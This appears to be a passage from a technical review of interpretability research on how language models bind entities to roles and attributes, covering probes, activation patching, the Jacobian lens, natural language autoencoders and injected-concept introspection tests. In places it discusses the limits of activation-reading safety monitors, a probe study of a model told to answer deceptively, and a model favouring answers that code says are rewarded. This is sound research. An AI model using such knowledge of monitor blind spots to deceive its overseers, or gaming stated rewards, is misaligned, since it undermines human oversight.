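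The probe may also have had an easier task than reading a binding, because it was trained only on trials in which the model chose the wrong word. If the final activation encodes which words the prompt assigned to keys and which word the model is about to output, a linear probe could add a word's score for "assigned" and subtract its score for "about to be output". With two assigned words, this always picks the right one, even if the activation has no record of which key had which value. In a harder version, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. Ruling out the model's output would still leave two words, and the probe's accuracy at 256 tokens was 0.354. The results fit this explanation as well as they fit a stored binding that the model fails to use.

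Distance is part of the cause of these errors. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 correct answers out of 400, but it gave 399 when Karim and colleagues restated the right pairing every 128 tokens. The main experiments used models with only two to three billion parameters.

An earlier study had decoded whole statements from models that gave wrong answers. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Simple probes identified the names and attributes at individual tokens. The researchers then used the model's answers to derive a measure of binding between two tokens, which they used to decide which attribute belonged to whom.

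They first moved the binding IDs of the two people to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they considered adding a small vector x to one person's activation and y to that person's country, with the opposite changes for the other pair. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, F(0, 0) is 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives,

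H = ∂²F/∂x∂y,

shows which pairs of directions restore the binding when they occur together. The 50 most important dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange the bindings of two people. This worked even in passages about three people, although the calculation had used only two. Unlike an ordinary probe's directions, these depend on what changes the network's answers.

The researchers then told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the right answer, or fine-tuned it to give wrong answers in Spanish. Its answers got worse, but the decoded statements stayed accurate. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often have a faithful record of the text but give answers that don't match it. But a model may well depend on the right answer to produce its opposite, so wrong output is weak evidence that a network isn't using a binding.

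In passages about three people, the measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. When Feng and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes about occupations, the decoded bindings were biased, though less than the model's answers. Some of the error seems to arise when the model forms the binding, so no decoding method could correct it.

### What a probe reads and what moves the output

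A high probe score doesn't show how large a part a property plays in an activation, either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) read the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the current speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which property accounts for more of the activation. Shen and colleagues suggest reversing the probe, so that it predicts the activation from a list of properties, and checking how much worse the prediction gets without each one. McCoy and colleagues used probes of this kind when they rebuilt activations from words and roles. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the probe still doesn't test what the network does with the property.

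Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made that test for truth, a simpler property than a binding. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a probe direction w that reads truth from the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder splits the probe's reading into contributions from separate features:

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

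Here f is the strength of a feature and d is its direction. The researchers ranked the features by the size of w · d, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each feature, and again by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

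The contrast is partly built in, because the researchers selected the shared features for their influence on the output. It was also smaller (12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%) when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". Still, Tiwari and colleagues show that even when a probe's direction as a whole influences behaviour, the features it weights most aren't necessarily the ones responsible.

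### Working out the state when asked

Bindings can also change as a text goes on. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found no record of the whole scene, updated after each sentence, from which a probe could read all the current bindings. Their passages list the contents of seven boxes and then add instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." At the end, the model has to output the contents of one box.

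The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. One kind located each object among all the boxes, and its accuracy on objects from the passage stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). The other predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question named, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). The model also didn't process the instructions one layer at a time, since earlier states of the box weren't easier to read in earlier layers. It seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it has identified the relevant box. This agrees with Oh and Demberg's finding that a model keeps its original record unchanged and redirects the search when a question arrives.

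After a "remove" instruction, a probe can read a binding that the model doesn't use. The probe could detect that the jar was gone from Box 2 both at the word "jar" and, more accurately, at the box number. Tang and colleagues erased what the probe reads at each place. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore relies on a cruder record that the jar is gone, which doesn't include the box it left. For "put" instructions, erasing the record at the box number did change the answer.

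If this account is right, the model should wrongly treat objects as missing from boxes that nobody has touched. Tang and colleagues wrote new passages to test this, and the table shows how often the model made the error.

| Passage | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
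| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

A reader might treat the instruction about the hat as a slip and remove it anyway, so the case of the two pills is a fairer test. In the smaller model, erasing the record at the object's word brought the object back in 73% of the failures with the pills but only 24% of those with the peach, where the order of the instructions also matters. Both models are now old, and the larger one already made fewer of these errors. The passages are valuable evidence because an account based on interventions predicted mistakes that the model then made on ordinary text, with no activations altered.

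### Copies can hide use

Even if an intervention doesn't change the output, the network may still use the targeted information, because another component may supply it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. A component's direct contribution to the output therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation of this kind across ordinary text and in several models.

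*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how hard backup heads are to detect. In GPT-2 small, earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backup heads for naming the person who receives something in a sentence. The backups look unimportant when disabled one at a time, so ranking heads by that effect places a backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking heads by how much their importance grows after removing the three main heads raises the figure to 94%.

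This objection weakens one of Bogdan and Lindsey's two negative results more than the other. When they asked for the name of the tall character, Alice's own tokens still encoded that she was tall, so the model could have answered without using the copy on the next character's tokens. Ruling this out would require erasing the trait from Alice's tokens and then testing whether changing the copy changes the name. Asking whether anyone was tall is a better test. In that case, the copied activations on Bob's tokens were the only record in the list of a tall character, and the answer still didn't change.

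The box experiment is similarly inconclusive. When Tang and colleagues erased the record at "jar" alone, the model's output again placed the removed jar in the box, which suggests that the record at the box number didn't compensate. But the erasure worked in early layers, and it may have stopped the information from reaching the box number at all.

### Interventions can create an effect

The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can push a network into a state that it never enters on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, their values are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

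Now we run the network on an input of 1 and copy in parts of its state from a run on an input of 5.

| What we copy | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first two | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The single direction with the largest effect | 3.0, 2.5, 4.3 | 9.3 |
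| The whole state | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

Copying along the direction halfway between the first two neurons works as well as copying the third, although neither of the first two passes the input on. The first neuron varies with the input, and copying along this direction transfers that variation to the second neuron, which is normally silent but can affect the output. The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and testing again. In this example, that removes the first neuron and leaves the second, and copying the second alone does nothing because it is silent for every input.

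The direction with the largest effect moves the output from 1 to 9.3, although the whole state moves it only to 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, and here the rest lowers it by about 4.3.

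This matters because researchers usually train a subspace with distributed alignment search, which optimises it to make the intended answer more likely and so favours directions with inflated effects. In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one word of a film review, copying the whole state produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying the trained direction produced 86%. Much of the excess came from making the model attend more to a token than it otherwise would have.

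The training objective was the main cause. In the last state before the output, directions trained in the usual way had a typical effect 1.6 to 3.0 times that of changing the input, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the real effect had a typical error of 3%.

This problem affects the binding experiments to different degrees. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their markers by averaging activations, without selecting for an effect on the answer. Three of Bogdan and Lindsey's four tests copied complete activations, so no training could have inflated their results. Steele and colleagues trained their subspaces to change the colour that a model named, so their results need to be compared with those from copying the whole vector, although a whole vector carries much besides the binding. Copying whole vectors can also create an unnatural state. In the question about tall characters,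 the patched run had one token that described Alice as funny and another that described the previous character as tall, which no real list would produce.

### The observer still chooses the variable

An intervention tests only the variable the researcher chose. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for a previous entity, and Tang and colleagues looked for objects that are present, absent or removed. A network might divide the same activations in some other way. Sutter and colleagues showed that a wrong variable can still pass the test if the translation between network and algorithm is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated.

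Two of their theorem's assumptions explain how such a translation can succeed. Different inputs must lead to different hidden states, and every output must have some hidden state that produces it. A powerful enough translation can then work out the input from the hidden state, run any algorithm on it, and choose a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer. The researcher credits this computation to the network, but in effect the translation performs it.

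Even the location of a variable can depend on the translation. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear translations, the results of comparing each pair were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers. With nonlinear translations, the algorithm and the network agreed almost perfectly in every layer, and agreement exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that only stores the first item, agreement stayed near 50% with every translation they tried, which they attributed to the translation's limited capacity.

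Suppose someone claims that a token's vector contains a variable for the colour of the square. If the vector is a plain sum of features, no translation can find that variable. But if the vector differs at all between our two scenes, an unrestricted translation can find the variable, even if the difference doesn't affect later layers. A test of use that allows unrestricted translations therefore shows little more than that the pairing is decodable.

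Bindings can be identified from inside the network only relative to a researcher's choice of task, variable and simple enough translation. The evidence can still go against that choice, as Ma and Kanai argue. For example, the record on Bob's tokens could have affected all four answers but affected only two, and CodeLlama could have kept the pill in Box 3 but usually lost it. These experiments can't provide a complete list of the network's bindings, because a record that the network hasn't used for any question so far may matter for the next one.

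## Whether a model can report its own bindings

A language model reports a binding whenever it answers a question about who did what. If it reads "The doctor treated the lawyer" and is asked who gave the treatment, the answer "the doctor" pairs an entity with a role. Feng and Steinhardt's exchanges showed that such answers depend on the stored pairing. But the question supplies the role, so the model only has to retrieve the entity. A model would have fuller access to its bindings if it stored them in a form that it could put into words, and that an observer could read in the model's own vocabulary without choosing the labels.

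### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a form in Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), measures how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's later output.

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to this vector spreads through the remaining layers, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes the resulting change in the final layer's vector at token t′. The lens averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts, and over all pairs of tokens in them with t′ at or after t:

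J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation h, we multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and apply the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself uses to turn final vectors into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The J-lens produces a ranked list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one word, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output that word.

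The averaging matters because many directions raise a word's score in only one context. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, one direction raises the score for "eight" by 4 in a single prompt about spiders and has no effect in the rest, while another raises it by 1 in every prompt. Their average effects are 0.004 and 1, so the lens picks out the second.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the choice by allowing only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to it. In their measurements, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

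The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

### A format that many layers share

The J-space would be a poor candidate for a general interpretation of the activations if each J-lens vector served only one later computation. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one vector could serve several by replacing the component for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. With the same replacement, the model answered each question as if it were about China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials,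 or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement.

The model's weights show the same pattern. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they amplify the directions that individual neurons write no more than random ones. Certain attention heads also copy J-lens vectors from token to token with little distortion. When researchers added a concept to the model's activations, the model could name it 54% of the time. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced that rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

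Reports depend disproportionately on this small component. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept, such as a sport or a country, into its J-space component, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the concept the model was representing. The J-space component brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

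Other computations bypass the J-space. A model whose "Spanish" component was replaced by "French" identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

These results suggest that an interpretation of the J-space may come from the network itself. The labels come from the weights that the model uses to produce words, and each direction is labeled according to its effect on later output. But the researchers chose the prompts, the number of vectors and the restriction to single tokens, and the words got their meanings from human text. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and others, Butlin and colleagues of Eleos AI Research add that the broad influence of J-lens vectors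 may partly follow from the method. A search for directions that affect later output should find influential ones, even if they affect it in different ways. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that models have a working memory of this kind but does not consider the J-lens a canonical way to read it.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a J-lens list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are bound together, and they consider it plausible that the model organises them in some way the lens can't detect. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's real workspace might have separate representations for a dog as agent and a dog as patient. The J-lens has only one vector for "dog", so if both representations make the word equally likely, the lens gives the same reading for both.

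### A test of roles

A safety monitor that read only a list of active concepts might find "model", "user" and "deceive" on it, but couldn't tell whether the model meant to trick the user or the other way round. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom. They used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, of which only the last is instruction-tuned.

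The study used 2,400 sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse or driver and passenger. Each group of four sentences puts a target entity in each role, agent and patient, twice, once in first position and once in second. One group is "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". A probe that relied on word order alone would therefore fail.

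The researchers took activations about three quarters of the way through each model and split them into a J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and everything else. They trained linear probes to classify the target as the agent or the patient. For comparison, they also trained probes on a random 16-dimensional subspace. The table gives the accuracy at the last token of the sentence, where chance is 0.50.

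| Model | Full residual stream | Everything outside the J-space component | Random subspace | J-space component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

The role is easy to read from the full stream, and removing the J-space component hardly changes that. Reading the role from the component alone works slightly worse than reading it from 16 random dimensions out of Qwen's 5,120. Quadratic probes didn't close the gap. The J-space scores are still a little above 0.50, and the best reached 0.645 in one set of tests with different probe settings, so "little information about roles" describes the result better than "none".

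These figures apply only to pairs of entities that the probe had seen in training, although the paper's description of its method suggests otherwise. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283 for the full stream and 0.320 for the J-space. The labels may explain part of this drop. At the end of a sentence, "agent" means that the target is the agent, and training on doctors and teachers gives the probe no information about whether the driver or the passenger is the target. That would explain accuracy near 0.50, but not accuracy so far below it. The near-perfect figures therefore don't establish that the last token has a general code for "agent".

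Reading the activation at the target's own token removes this ambiguity. Probes tested there on a new pair scored 0.594 to 0.644 with the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 with the J-space. No probe could score perfectly at this token, because a model's vector at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector at "doctor" is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". A probe would have to guess whenever the target came first in such a pair, so it could score at most 75% on these pairs. This test gives better evidence that the J-space lacks a general code for roles, but the margin is much smaller than in the table.

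A more serious limitation is that Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence, so the question couldn't affect the activations that their probes read. Gurnee and colleagues placed different questions before the same passage and found that what enters the J-space depends on the task. "Adjective" appeared in the lens when they asked what part of speech came next, but not when they asked which word came next, even though the model correctly continued with an adjective. Asking "Who treated someone?" before the sentence would show whether a model adds roles to the J-space when the task requires them.

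### Steering and ablation

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the role by pushing the activation along a fitted direction. They measured the log odds the model gave the target, "doctor", over "lawyer". In the group of sentences above, the log odds averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient, a gap of 10.25.

A push that only makes the model more likely to say "doctor" might add 2 to every figure and leave the gap at 10.25. The doctor is already the agent in the other sentences, so a push that makes the model treat the doctor as the agent should mostly raise the second figure and shrink the gap. The researchers' binding score is how much the gap shrinks, averaged over pushes towards agent and towards patient.

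In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards agent raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing towards patient lowered them by 0.99. A random push of the same size had almost no effect. But the gap didn't shrink. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a binding score of −0.18, compared with −0.22 for a push along the direction for an entity absent from the sentence. Qwen's answers didn't follow the direction of the push.

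Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the J-space has directions that steer what a model reports about roles but not the representation it uses to assign them. A simpler explanation is that the direction they found makes the model answer "doctor", whatever the doctor's role. They averaged the gradient of the score for "doctor" minus the score for the other entity, over sentences in which the doctor had either role. This is close to the recipe for a J-lens vector, and it should produce such a direction. As the paper describes it, the procedure also doesn't confine the direction to the J-space. Their other method targeted roles more directly, by subtracting the average activation for entities in the patient role from the average for those in the agent role. But at the last token, its directions were too unstable to use, and pushing activations along them didn't change the answers.

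A check on the editing method also failed. Exchanging the J-lens components of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the second word a more likely answer. The researchers required its probability to rise by at least 0.05, but it rose by only 0.0012 in Qwen, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT. They made each edit in one layer and at one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues exchanged components at every token and across a band of layers. Nanda's team repeated some of the original experiments on the same Qwen model and found only a weak effect on verbal reports, even with these broader edits. With edits this weak, the experiment could fail to detect a binding that is present in the J-space.

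The ablation experiment gave a clearer result in one model. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from one token and compared the effect on role questions and on questions about which person matched a professional description. The deficit in the table is the share of its margin that the model lost on role questions, minus the share it lost on the other questions. All figures are for removal at the target's own token.

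| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-space contents specifically damaged answers about roles. The result held for two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, which Blank, Bhatia and Nanda developed to reduce the errors that build up when calculating effects backwards through many layers. The paper also calls the R-lens indexed by relations instead of words, which doesn't fit its account of how the lens works. Removing the J-space contents at the last token had no such effect in any model.

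Dawlah and colleagues don't count the similar deficit in Gemma-3-12B because its two kinds of question failed a test of equal difficulty, which allowed a difference in accuracy of 0.02. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on the comparison questions "held" at 0.920, while role accuracy started at 0.990. If 0.920 was also the starting figure, the difference was 0.07 and that model should have failed too. The count of one model in three is therefore less secure than it appears.

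Removing the vectors could cause this damage even if they didn't record the role. When the doctor comes first in an active or passive sentence, the model hasn't yet processed the words that determine the doctor's role. Removing the vectors at that token might take away something the model needs later to form or retrieve the binding, such as the doctor's identity in a form that later layers can use.

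Despite these problems, the results show that the most active J-lens words give little information about who did what, at least at the tokens tested and before anyone asks about roles. A probe can find far more elsewhere in the stream. That is enough reason not to infer who is deceiving whom from a list of these words, although the study included no sentences about deception. The results don't show that the J-space never holds bindings. They also don't show that the models use the role information outside it, because the researchers didn't remove that information and check the answers. The models can report roles in the ordinary sense, since they answered between 79% and 99% of the role questions correctly before any editing.

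### Descriptions in sentences

A sentence can express a role that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to translate activations into text and back. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

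‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models begin as copies of the one under study and first practise on summaries of text. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Training rewards the verbaliser for stating roles correctly only to the extent that roles affect the activation. Suppose the activations for "the doctor treated the lawyer" and its reverse differ by a squared distance equal to 4% of the total variance. If the description left out who treated whom, the reconstructor could output the midpoint, which would add an error of 1%. Stating the wrong role would add 4%. A fifth or more of the variance is already unexplained, so the verbaliser could leave out roles and still do well.

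The model could also infer the bindings from what is likely. The descriptions often contain false details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Who treated whom in "the lawyer treated the doctor" is the same kind of detail. Language models learn in training that doctors usually treat people, so correct roles in ordinary sentences would be weak evidence that a model can report its bindings. A fair test would need sentences with unlikely roles.

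Dawlah and colleagues propose a comparison with natural language autoencoders as future work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluations of these autoencoders grade claims as themes, entities or specific details, which doesn't isolate roles. Their closest experiment uses a prompt where the user asks for an odd number but a line of code shows that even numbers are rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

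This shows that the descriptions can capture something the model acts on, but the result doesn't depend on binding. The edit replaced one concept with another, and a list containing "even" and "penalty" already differs from one containing "even" and "reward". The same method could test roles by changing "the doctor treated the lawyer" to "the lawyer treated the doctor" and then asking the model who treated someone. Both sentences contain the same words, so a change in the answer would have to come from their arrangement.

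### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers have also asked models directly about their activations. An experimenter tells a model that someone may have injected a "thought", adds the vector for a concept to the residual stream, and asks whether the model detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Gurnee and colleagues tried this with J-lens vectors. They added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message and began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. In most trials with different concepts, the model named the right one. It didn't produce the word earlier in its reply, so the injection wasn't forcing the word out at every opportunity. But a J-lens vector is by definition a disposition to say a word, and the prepared reply gave the model an obvious place to say it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the concept is available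 for a report than that the model noticed it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested separately whether models can detect an injected concept and whether they can name it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using the difference between activations on prompts about the concept and on neutral prompts. At the best layer for each measure, and counting only coherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect an injection 53.9% of the time but named the right concept only 13.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model claimed a detection in runs without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

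The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. About three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then fill in a likely word. Two further results support this:

- Putting the concept's name into the model's earlier reply improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by no more than 11.4.
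- Stopping the injection before the model began its answer greatly reduced how often it named the concept, which suggests that correct names come largely from the continuing push towards the word.

Even the claims to detect something need caution. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the settings where this didn't happen, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the detection is probably real, even allowing for a general tendency to say yes.

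### From naming a concept to reporting a binding

Naming an injected concept doesn't show that a model can access what the concept is bound to. In these experiments, the experimenter adds "lightning" to a whole stretch of text rather than to one entity in it, so the concept isn't bound to anything in particular. The answer is a single word, so a model could pass every trial with only a list of active concepts.

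A test of binding must change only the pairing and keep the concepts fixed, as Feng and Steinhardt did when they swapped the markers on two countries. The model then answered that Alice was in Bangkok, Bob's city, although the passage still placed her in the capital of France. By the functionalist standard, that answer counts as a report of the stored binding. Some bindings that the network uses fail this standard. In Bogdan and Lindsey's lists, for example, the record of the previous character's trait had almost no effect when the model had to name the character with a given trait.

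The answer "Bangkok" is still a statement about Alice, not about the model's activations. A model with access to the binding itself might also detect that its record of where Alice lives conflicts with the passage. To test this, an experimenter could swap the markers, ask the model whether anything had changed, and then ask which pairing was affected. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest how this test could mislead: a model might correctly report that something was wrong but then name Alice only because the passage mentions her first. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to swap different pairs in passages with several people and check whether the model's answer followed the pair that had changed.
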